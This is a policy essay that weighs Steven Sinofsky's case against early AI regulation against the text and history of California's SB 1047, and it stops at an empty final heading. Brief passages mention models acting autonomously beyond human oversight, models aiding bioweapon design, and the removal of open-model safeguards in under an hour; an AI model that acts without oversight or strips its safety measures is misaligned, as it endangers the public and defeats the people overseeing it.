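# Steven Sinofsky's Case Against AI Regulation and California's SB 1047

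## What SB 1047 would have required

Steven Sinofsky is a former Microsoft executive and a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the Silicon Valley venture capital firm known as a16z. He joined Microsoft in 1989 as an engineer on developer tools and later oversaw six major releases of Office, according to the speaker biography SaaStr's *Steven Sinofsky*. He became president of the Windows division in 2009, left in November 2012, about three weeks after Windows 8 launched, and joined a16z in August 2013, according to E-Commerce Times' *Former Windows Boss Sinofsky Resurfaces in VC World*. A board partner represents the firm on the boards of companies it has invested in. In his announcement, quoted in CRN's *Former Windows Chief Sinofsky Joins VC Firm Andreessen Horowitz*, Sinofsky said he would "not be a full-time member of the firm." a16z's *What Running Windows at Microsoft Taught Steven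 Sinofsky About Apple* (April 2026) still called him a board partner. He publishes his essays separately in a newsletter, which he introduced in *Hardcore Software* in December 2020 as a serialized memoir of the PC era.

Sinofsky argues that governments should not regulate AI models before real problems appear. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have done that. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. It targeted catastrophic harm from AI models that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. No essay in Sinofsky's newsletter list for that year has the bill in its title, so testing his argument against SB 1047 has to start with the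 bill's contents.

### Which models the bill covered

The bill applied to "covered models". Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would estimate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so salaries and data did not count toward it.

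Some made-up but plausible inputs show how the tests interact. Take a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Then:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

A run just over 10^26 operations therefore meets both the compute test and the cost test. If the price of computing fell by three quarters, the same run would cost about $35 million. It would still meet the compute test but not the cost test, so the bill would no longer cover it.

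| Illustrative price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Test that decides coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | Compute |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 | Both at once |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | Cost |

Early drafts, including the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in the spring of 2024, set a 10^26 compute threshold with no cost test. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the cost test was added because computing gets cheaper as technology improves, so a compute threshold alone would eventually have covered smaller companies. By design, the test also would have excluded models of a given size once they became cheap enough to train, whatever dangerous abilities they had, which is odd for a safety law.

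SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations resetting the compute threshold by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the date, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations until it acted. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would have been adjusted automatically for inflation from 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that any other change to it would need new legislation. Brookings wrote that the board could raise "these thresholds" if they became a problem, but that was true only of the compute thresholds. The agency could also have lowered the compute threshold, but the bill still would not have covered a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million.

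Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) became the developer of a new covered model, with the full set of duties, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million in computing. At the illustrative $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million. At 50 cents an hour, they cost $10.4 million, just above the threshold. People who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations, as Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, stressed in an explainer (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*).

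The original developer's duties extended to "derivatives", meaning unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. The drafting was untidy, because the clause on smaller fine-tuning runs, read literally, covered only those costing more than $10 million and left cheaper ones off the list. The gap probably mattered little, because the developer still had to assess the risks of later modification, and a harm still counted if the original model had "materially enabled" it.

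### What developers had to do

Everything in the bill turned on the risk of "critical harm". AGORA's copy of the final text defines this as any of the following, where a covered model or a derivative caused or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
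- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin explained the word "ordinary" with an example. If a model pieced together obscure virology papers into a recipe for a bioweapon, the exception would not apply, even though every paper was public.

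Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modification of the model, and what conditions would trigger a shutdown. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to put a named senior person in charge of the protocol, review it every year, publish a redacted copy, and show the attorney general the full version on request. The bill set the topics the protocol had to cover but left most of the contents to the company.

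Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill's strictest provision prohibited commercial or public release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. But the developer made that judgment, and no official had to approve a model before release, so the Assembly committee was right to insist that this was not a licensing system.

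After releasing a model, a developer would have had to have an independent auditor examine its compliance every year, starting in 2026, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, the first within 30 days of release. Developers would also have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its outputs) or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

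The shutdown requirement particularly alarmed people who work on open-source models, because anyone may download and run the weights, and nobody can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. The final text required developers to be able to stop training and to shut down only the copies they controlled. According to Brookings, the 20 June version had been ambiguous because it limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but also applied it to "a covered model" without qualification. The early fear therefore had some basis in the wording, but the August text removed the ambiguity.

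Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. A court would have looked at the quality of the developer's plan, whether the developer had followed it, how the plan compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Brookings pointed out that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well have found it careless to publish the weights of a dangerous model whose safeguards could be removed so easily. Brookings added that existing law already imposes reasonable care on AI developers, so the bill mostly spelled out what the standard means for them. That is true of the duty of care itself, but negligence law does not require the audits, published plans and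 signed statements that the bill would have required.

The bill also covered companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at that rate. When a customer used enough of a cluster to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, payment method and purpose, and be able to shut the work down.

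### Enforcement, whistleblowers and public computing

California's attorney general would have enforced the bill through civil lawsuits. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later ones up to 30 percent. For the $139 million run in the example above, the maximum penalties would be about $14 million and $42 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders.

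The percentage penalty applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. In the June version that the Assembly committee described, a similar condition applied to court orders and damages but not to the penalty. Brookings called the new restriction the most significant amendment and attributed it to a request from the AI company Anthropic. It judged that the change greatly weakened the bill, because the state could now sue only when critical harm had happened or was imminent. The final wording was a little stronger than Brookings suggested. The harm or imminent danger could be of a more ordinary kind, well short of $500 million, and court orders did not depend on it, though Calvin noted that California courts grant them only against a threat of irreparable injury. Sinofsky's objection to regulating in advance therefore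 only partly fits the bill, since its duties applied before anything had gone wrong but its heaviest penalties mostly applied only afterward.

SB 1047 would have barred developers from retaliating against employees who told the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner about a breach of the bill or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers also could not have stopped employees from making such reports. These protections would have extended to contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and to warnings about models below the size thresholds if the employer was a covered developer. Each developer would have needed an anonymous internal channel for complaints, with monthly updates to the person who had complained.

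The bill also aimed to help people build AI. It would have created a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would widen access to computing power and be housed at the University of California if possible. The consortium's report would have been due by 1 January 2026. None of this would have started until the legislature funded it in a budget.

### The August amendments and the votes

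Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the legislature amended it ten times before the end of August. Many public arguments about SB 1047 were therefore about different versions of the bill. The largest set of changes came out of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 15 August.

Those changes removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator that would have received companies' safety plans and compliance certificates. They gave its main remaining tasks (resetting the compute figure, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors) to the existing Government Operations Agency. They kept the Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's rules and expanded it from five members to nine, with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry, academics, and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the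 board regulated.

The amended bill also dropped the penalty of perjury. Under earlier versions, developers would have had to certify compliance under that penalty, and critics warned that engineers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings considered this a misreading, since perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement. In place of perjury, the amended bill relied on the state's existing civil liability for false statements in documents filed with the government. Prosecutors rarely charge perjury and rarely win, so the change probably made little practical difference.

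The standard of care changed more, from "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk to "reasonable care" to prevent such risks. Opponents often described the earlier standard as a demand for proof of safety, although the earlier text stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." Brookings judged that the change probably made the standard somewhat less rigorous but more legally predictable, because courts have centuries of precedent on reasonable care and far less on reasonable assurance. The same amendments added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning and let developers settle on specific tests before release instead of before training.

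The bill passed each vote comfortably, though with more opposition after the first. The Senate approved it 32–1 on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill's progress, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly passed it on 28 August. The official count in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) was 48–16, but CalMatters (2024) reported 48–15, and a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave 49–15. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 on 29 August, and the bill went to Newsom on 9 September.

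## Sinofsky's argument against regulating AI in advance

### What Sinofsky published, and when

Web searches for Sinofsky and SB 1047, including one of his posts on X, found no direct statement by him about the bill, though he may have mentioned it in passing. Sinofsky's *Sitemap* for 2024 lists 13 entries, numbered 213 to 225, whose titles cover topics such as software redesigns, the US antitrust complaint against Apple and books to give as gifts.

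A few of those essays touch on AI or on regulation. In late January 2024, about two weeks before Wiener introduced the bill, Sinofsky attacked the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law aimed at the largest technology platforms, in *215. Building Under Regulation*. In June, Sinofsky (2024) took up a reader's question about operating systems in *219. On AI Requiring a New OS*. In November, he wrote about the hardships of people who upend an industry in *223. On the Toll of Being a Disruptor*. Between the June and November essays, he came closest to the SB 1047 debate in *220. Are AI Expectations Too High or Misplaced?*, which he edited from his X posts. Without naming a bill, he complained that hype about chatbots replacing search engines had implied that "anything so powerful needed immediate regulation."

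a16z did record a discussion of the bill in June 2024, a16z's *California’s Senate Bill 1047*, but the speakers were Anjney Midha and Derrick Harris. The firm's summary of a conversation with Sinofsky himself, a16z's *AI Doesn’t Need New Rules Yet* (July 2026), covers regulation and open source without naming SB 1047. So a16z's arguments about the bill can't stand in for his.

Sinofsky made his fullest argument in *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, a response to President Biden's executive order on AI. He wrote it the week Biden issued the order, about three months before SB 1047 existed. The order and the bill shared a compute threshold, and many of his objections are general enough that they could be applied to the bill, though whether he would have applied them the same way is a guess.

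### Executive orders and legislatures

The essay opens by objecting to the use of an executive order to regulate AI. Sinofsky wrote that such an order covers only what existing statutes let a president regulate, which may not be what most needs regulating. He added that it leaves no history of debate and that the next president can cancel it. President Trump did revoke the AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

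Very little of this applies to SB 1047. Wiener's bill went through committee hearings, published analyses, ten rounds of amendment and recorded votes. Sinofsky told people who believed they had evidence of catastrophic risk to "embark on the legislative process and use democracy to validate those concerns," as Wiener did.

Sinofsky's complaint about definitions is also weak when applied to SB 1047. Biden's order took its definition of AI from a 2020 law that funded AI research. Sinofsky pointed out that this definition would cover a finance spreadsheet that recommends buying or selling stocks, and he objected that nobody had debated the wording. California's legislators argued over their bill's wording for months, and its main duties applied to covered models, which would not have included spreadsheets.

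Sinofsky took the absence of a federal AI law as a sign that Congress saw no urgency. Wiener agreed that Washington should handle the issue, Fortune (2024) reported, but said "Congress has a very poor record in terms of regulating the tech sector" and cited data privacy, social media and net neutrality. His examples support him on this narrow point. Congress had stalled for years on matters that many of its own members called urgent, so its failure to pass an AI law was weak evidence about the danger. That doesn't mean one state should write rules for an industry that sells everywhere, but Sinofsky didn't make that separate objection in the essay.

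### The imagined rules of the 1970s

Sinofsky built the essay around a thought experiment about regulating earlier computing technologies. He imagines regulators in the early days of the microprocessor who worry about machines doing arithmetic faster than people, so they cap the speed of chips or the size of the numbers they can handle. Others fear an all-knowing network and limit how many computers can join the internet. In his most detailed case, only IBM may build large databases. Everyone else must stay under a set size or follow rules so burdensome that no small company can raise the money to compete, and IBM helps write those rules.

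Sinofsky insisted that such limits were not fantasies, because many people at the time would have liked them. The government chose not to impose them. As he put it, "We regulated problems we knew about not inventions we hoped to not have." Modern AI runs on the chips, databases and networks that followed.

The chip and network examples involve caps, which SB 1047 did not have. A developer could have trained a model ten times over the threshold, provided it wrote the plan, ran the tests and took reasonable care. The database example is closer to the bill because size triggers the duties there too. But a rule like Wiener's would reverse the roles in that example, putting the burden on IBM and exempting the small database company.

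Sinofsky's choice of examples also weakens his argument, because any limit on technologies that turned out well looks foolish in hindsight. Recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) fits his argument less well. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for research on it, although nobody was known to have been hurt by it. The agency loosened the guidelines over the following years as the experiments proved safer than feared. Someone on Sinofsky's side could fairly answer that the fears were overblown, but these were rules about how to invent, adopted in advance, and a biotechnology industry still grew.

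Sinofsky used nuclear technology as a warning, writing that the United States has many warheads and few power plants because the government made that choice. His complaint about power plants is reasonable, but it is a poor argument for leaving a technology unregulated when the feared outcome is mass casualties, since hardly anyone wishes governments had waited for an accident before controlling enriched uranium.

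### "No in-market problems"

Sinofsky's analogies rest on the principle that regulation should respond to harm that has already happened. AI was so new, he wrote, that there were "no in-market products, and that means no in-market problems" on which to base rules. In his essay on the Digital Markets Act, he called the opposing view the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act before anyone has shown harm, and said it was the main driver of AI regulation.

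Sinofsky seems to have meant that nobody yet had enough experience with AI to know which problems would matter. He knew the claim was literally false, because a few lines earlier he had mentioned AI products that had been on the market for less than a year. His best example is Trustworthy Computing, Microsoft's program to make its software secure, which the company launched when the PC was about 20 years old and engineers knew how it failed. He wrote that if someone had ordered software makers in 1990 to send out security patches, they would have lacked the engineering discipline, connections and testing tools to do it reliably. He put AI in 2023 at roughly the same stage as the PC in 1990, so a law requiring trustworthy answers from chatbots would have been like one requiring bug-free software.

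SB 1047 did not demand that. It required reasonable care against a short list of extreme harms and let the developer choose most of the tests. But part of Sinofsky's argument holds. He praised NIST, the federal standards agency, as an organization that works best when it has practical experience to build on, and in 2024 there was no agreed way to measure whether a model could "materially enable" an attack. A developer would have had to use tests that its own researchers considered immature to decide whether an "unreasonable risk" remained. The bill would have compared each developer's care with that of its peers, which is workable but gives little guidance to whoever goes first.

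Sinofsky's own account of Windows also shows the harm that waiting can cause. According to him, viruses and malware "brought the PC to its knees", and Microsoft needed a 36-month, all-hands project to try to secure Windows XP. The PC recovered, but the case for regulating early is strongest where the first bad event might be too large to treat as a lesson, and SB 1047 covered only harms on that scale. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, took the opposite view to Sinofsky's when she defended the bill's whistleblower rules, saying in a statement quoted by The Markup (2024) that government protections "should not be limited to the known risks of advanced AI."

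Waiting to regulate has another drawback, which Sinofsky himself described. European regulators pursued Microsoft over its browser, and in response he personally designed the "browser ballot", a screen that asked hundreds of millions of European PC users to choose a browser. By the time it appeared, around January 2010, Google's Chrome was already winning on quality and the real competition had moved to phones. "The regulators came even later," he wrote. He therefore faults governments for acting too early on AI and too late on browsers. These complaints are compatible if regulators are bad at judging where technology is going, which is probably what he thinks. But in that case, waiting until harm appears wouldn't help much, because officials may still fix the wrong thing.

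In the 2024 piece on expectations, Sinofsky gave a more specific reason for calm. He called fears that language models would design chemical weapons "peak over-fitting of concerns", when the same models could lead a person astray on how to bake cookies. This was a fair criticism of the chatbots of the time, but it has little bearing on SB 1047, which was aimed at models larger than any then known to exist. The argument also works only if a model that is unreliable at one task must be harmless at another, but an attacker who can check the answers or try repeatedly doesn't need a model that is always right.

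### Compute thresholds

Sinofsky's most technical objection is to the computing thresholds. Biden's order set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, models trained mainly on biological data with more than 10^23, and computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. SB 1047 reused the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds.

Sinofsky compared fixed numerical limits to an imaginary law on early spreadsheets. A regulator notices that the largest spreadsheets have 255 rows and concludes that anything larger would be too complex for people to understand. The number actually comes from the 8-bit integers programmers were using, and it is obsolete within five years. Sinofsky attributed it to the 8086 processor, which was a 16-bit chip, but the error doesn't affect his argument. Programmers can also get around such limits, so a fixed number may only lead to odd engineering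 choices.

Sinofsky's argument is strong as a criticism of the 10^26 computing threshold alone. The bill's $100 million cost test addresses half of the problem, since it would have kept the bill from covering smaller companies as computing got cheaper.

Better training methods are a bigger problem for the bill, because they let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed halves every year. An ability that requires 10^26 operations today would require 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and at $2 per chip-hour the cost would fall from $139 million to about $17 million. A new model with that ability would be under both thresholds, and the agency had no power to lower the cost threshold. Sinofsky worried that fixed thresholds would hold back innovation, but those in SB 1047 were at least as likely to exempt dangerous models.

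The biological threshold illustrates the same weakness. A run of 10^23 operations costs about $139,000 at the illustrative price. The order's drafters evidently thought a specialized model of that size could be worth watching, but SB 1047 had no equivalent threshold.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, gave probably the best defense of compute thresholds in his *Ninety-five Theses on AI* (2024), though he was replying to the general argument and not to Sinofsky. He defended thresholds as a temporary way to single out the few frontier laboratories for testing and disclosure. He argued that the usual alternative, regulating AI by how people use it, sounds friendlier to business but often reaches far more companies, as with the EU's AI Act. On this view, a threshold doesn't have to measure danger as long as it sorts developers easily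 before training starts, using something they already know, so that a hospital or a small software firm can tell at once that it is exempt.

Hammond's defense seems right for a rule that triggers paperwork and testing. The spreadsheet analogy doesn't address that kind of rule, because the imaginary spreadsheet law forbids the 256th row. The defense is less convincing for a permanent statute, because it relies on the word "temporary" and SB 1047 had no expiry date for its $100 million floor.

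Sinofsky said he had "no idea" where the order's numbers came from. He guessed, without offering evidence, that the companies testifying before Congress had supplied them and had chosen figures that would not interfere with their own plans.

### Existing law

Sinofsky argued that every use of AI already falls under some existing rule. A doctor, for example, cannot blame the computer for a bad diagnosis. Doctors, architects and inspectors stayed liable for their work when they began using PCs, and discrimination is illegal whether or not software is involved. He warned that treating AI as special would give insurers a reason to raise rates, plaintiffs' lawyers a new target and cautious professions an excuse to avoid useful tools.

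This argument is persuasive for professional services. The doctor has a license, an employer and insurance, and the patient knows whom to sue. SB 1047 dealt with situations that have none of these protections. Someone who uses a model to attack a power grid is already breaking the law, but may be abroad, anonymous or unable to pay for the damage. The doctor analogy doesn't address the open question of what the company that built the model owes the victims.

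Negligence law already applies here, as Brookings pointed out, and that helps both sides of the argument. If developers already owe reasonable care, the bill's standard was hardly as radical as its opponents said. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a company can't pay out more than it has. When the possible harm exceeds a developer's assets, the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to be careful. This is the standard economic argument for adding safety rules to liability. It applies most strongly to the smaller covered developers, which is a problem for anyone who also wants to exempt them from the rules.

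### Who gains from the rules

Sinofsky called the order "a clear case of regulatory capture". He counted 29 senior officials to whom it gave a role in overseeing AI, and argued that only the largest companies could deal with so many departments. He wrote that new firms already struggle with the ordinary security and health-privacy requirements for selling software in the United States. He argued that incumbents can also use special rules as a sales pitch, telling customers to stay with the supplier that is "trusted and legal."

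SB 1047 had a much simpler structure, with one enforcer, one rule-making agency and one board. Most of the incumbents it supposedly favored opposed it strongly. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google said it would make the state "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to Local News Matters (2024). OpenAI also opposed it and asked for federal action instead, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*.

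The large developers were divided over the bill. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked at OpenAI, listed Elon Musk among the supporters and quoted Anthropic's view that the benefits likely outweighed the costs (Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*). Anthropic is the most plausible case of regulatory capture. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credited it with many of the last amendments, but he thought that some of them weakened the bill's protections. Those changes eased the rules for every covered developer, whereas a company trying to burden its rivals would have pushed for stricter ones.

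Corporate opposition doesn't fully refute the argument, since a company can dislike a rule that hurts its rivals more. Suppose compliance costs $3 million a year. That is 3 percent of a $100 million training budget and 0.1 percent of a $3 billion one. The burden falls more heavily on the smaller firm, but this seems a minor concern when that firm has $100 million to spend on computing.

More than 130 startup founders and the startup incubator Y Combinator signed a letter against the bill anyway. Transformer's *Wiener* quotes the senator's assurance that "We’re not looking to cover startups", and the bill's text put no direct duties on them. The founders had a better case on indirect effects. Many startups build on models that large companies have trained and published for anyone to use. If the bill deterred those companies from publishing their models, startups would have to rent access from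 a few closed suppliers. Meta was the obvious example of such a publisher, which may explain why it and its would-be competitors both opposed the bill. This version of the capture argument depends entirely on how the bill would have affected open-source models.

### Open models and encryption

Sinofsky compared the threat to open source with the earlier fight over encryption. The US government once restricted the export of strong encryption software as a munition. It could not stop people from publishing the underlying research, which counted as speech, so it targeted the packaged product. Opponents printed the code on a T-shirt to show how absurd this was. Sinofsky thought the executive order was heading the same way. He suspected it was meant to invite a court fight with open-source developers, whose defeat the incumbents would have welcomed.

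He added that the internet already made possible the dangers the order listed, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. By the order's reasoning, he wrote, "one has to wonder how an Encyclopedia ever came to be." SB 1047 would have allowed an encyclopedia because it made an exception for information available elsewhere.

The encryption comparison does fit the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which could have caught open models whose safeguards are easy to remove. According to a Tech Policy Press article criticizing the bill, almost any digital tool can contribute to serious harm, as when software libraries end up in malware or messaging apps are used for fraud. The article argued that few if any developers would release open models, because juries would decide what "reasonable" meant only at trial. The August amendments softened the standard but left the decision with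 a court, so some of this chilling effect would have remained.

The comparison with encryption fails because the technologies do different things. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, and each new user makes online commerce a little safer. The controls kept that protection from people while the mathematics spread anyway. If an AI model gives real help with a biological weapon, the harm from one misuse could outweigh the benefits of a great many harmless uses. Sinofsky would presumably say that no such model existed, and in 2023 he had a point, but the bill's release rule would have mattered only once one did.

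Sinofsky ends his essay by recommending Mowshowitz's commentary on the executive order, but Mowshowitz has made the strongest argument against leaving open models alone until someone misuses them. He was responding to the common position that governments should regulate uses and not models, rather than to Sinofsky. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a private copy, remove its safeguards and train it further, unobserved. The police can still arrest a person who commits a crime with it, as they can with encryption, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of strangers have already copied. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it after the first serious misuse, which is how Sinofsky wants problems handled.

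## The a16z campaign and Wiener's reply

### How the campaign ran

SB 1047 attracted little notice until the California Senate passed it in May 2024. About two weeks later, on 6 June, a16z released a podcast on the bill and asked listeners to read the text and "spread the word." In the edited transcript, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, the main speaker, a16z general partner Anjney Midha (2024), said that founders and investors felt "blindsided" and urged Californians to call their Assembly members. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and said governments should go after people who misuse models instead.

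In late June, a16z published an open letter warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment (Fortune, 2024). Y Combinator sent its own letter. Wiener replied to both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He objected to their "letters, podcasts, social media posts, a website" and in particular rejected the claims that developers would go to prison for failing to foresee harm, that the bill would ban open-source releases, and that companies could escape it by leaving California. He added that he had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and was still waiting for detailed proposals from either firm. The plan had been public for nine months, though founders may well have felt blindsided, since few of them follow state senators' outlines.

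a16z's reply, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), came on 2 August in a 14-page letter from the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He wrote on behalf of a firm with more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers. It is the fullest statement of a16z's case, but it aged quickly. Less than two weeks later, the August amendments removed two of its main targets, the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division.

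On 15 August, a group of congressional Democrats from California publicly opposed the bill. They wrote that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected proven harms such as deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). They also claimed that it would force companies to follow federal guidance that didn't yet exist, but the final text only required developers to "consider" such guidance.

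a16z lobbied directly too, as Michigan Public (2024) reported, alongside OpenAI and trade groups representing Google and Meta. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* named one of the firm's lobbyists as Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor. Transformer strongly supported the bill, and searches turned up no state filing that confirms the hire or shows what a16z spent. Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), but that sum also covered dozens of other policies. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED's *How California lawmakers' AI bills could set a new code of conduct*.

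Martin Casado, another general partner, was the firm's most prominent public voice. He objected to making developers liable for what others do with their models. Fortune (2024) reported in December that he told a conference afterward, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" Casado had earlier retracted one of the firm's claims about AI, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely in *Lies and deception*, an article written with Transformer. In a November 2023 open letter to President Biden, a16z had said that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how AI models reach their outputs, had been "resolved".

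It is hard to judge how much a16z's campaign mattered, partly because most accounts of its influence come from the bill's supporters. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that investors had mobilized a network of AI companies and made the opposition look larger than it was. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, called a16z's campaign the most public and confrontational but doubted that the firm had the most political clout. It suggested that Ron Conway, an investor and longtime donor to Newsom, might have mattered more. It also cited a poll, worded with help from both sides, in which Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent, so the opponents seem to have succeeded without winning over the public.

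Sinofsky has no documented role in the campaign. Midha and Harris made the podcast, Ramaswamy signed the August letter, and neither the transcript nor the letter mentions Sinofsky. He has discussed other subjects with Casado on a16z's podcast, so they may well have influenced each other's views, but that does not show that he worked on the campaign.

### Where the other companies stood

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law (*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024). Anthropic offered in July to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and after the August changes it called the bill "substantially improved". Yet Anthropic, like OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon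 and Apple, belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill.

Meta, Microsoft and Google concentrated on testing and liability in their long letters to lawmakers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) noted that they said little about the whistleblower protections. That is understandable, since few companies want to be seen arguing against whistleblowers.

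### Did the bill create new liability?

Wiener argued that developers already faced broader liability than SB 1047 would impose, because anyone harmed by a model of any size can sue its developer for negligence. Under the bill, he wrote, only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs."

That poorly described the July version of the bill, which let the attorney general seek civil penalties for a violation that had harmed nobody. Anthropic was asking Wiener to drop this kind of enforcement, and he was reluctant. The August amendments brought the bill closer to his description, though a violation that caused ordinary property damage could still lead to a penalty.

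In comparing the bill with existing law, Wiener also left out that its duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws. A developer would therefore have faced both negligence suits and action by the attorney general.

Ramaswamy argued that existing liability was narrower than Wiener claimed. Contracts govern most use of software, he wrote, and California courts generally don't let a party to a contract sue for negligence over purely financial losses. That rule is real, but it has little to do with mass casualties, because people injured in an attack have usually signed nothing with the developer and their losses aren't purely financial. His argument is stronger for cyberattacks. If one causes a blackout, a shop that loses a week's sales often can't recover the money in a negligence suit, even if it has no contract with whoever was responsible. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected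 such claims by businesses that had lost income because of a large gas leak near Los Angeles.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), went beyond negligence law in other ways. It voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill onto its customers. It also required courts to disregard corporate structures that companies set up to avoid liability unreasonably. Ramaswamy was therefore right that the bill created new civil liability, even though the underlying duty of care was mostly old. He also objected that a court could order a developer to delete a model. The August amendments removed the explicit reference to deletion but still allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate."

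The prison claim was much weaker. Y Combinator's letter said developers could be jailed just for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. This was false even before August, since perjury requires a deliberate lie. The introduction to a16z's podcast transcript correctly tied the risk of jail to misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator, but Midha then spoke of founders risking "jail time or financial ruin just to advance the state of the art."

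Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but still worried that executives would have to swear to predictions, such as how much harm a model might cause, and could face charges for leaving out an unlikely disaster. Perjury requires a knowing lie, so a case over an honest omission ought to fail, though Brookings noted that some critics feared an ambitious prosecutor might bring one anyway.

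His better argument was that companies' lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable risk, making the certificates useless to anyone trying to learn which risks were serious. He cited research on financial disclosures that found a similar effect. Removing the perjury penalty probably reduced this problem without ending it, because executives still had to sign an annual assessment of the harms a model might cause.

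### Could it reach startups?

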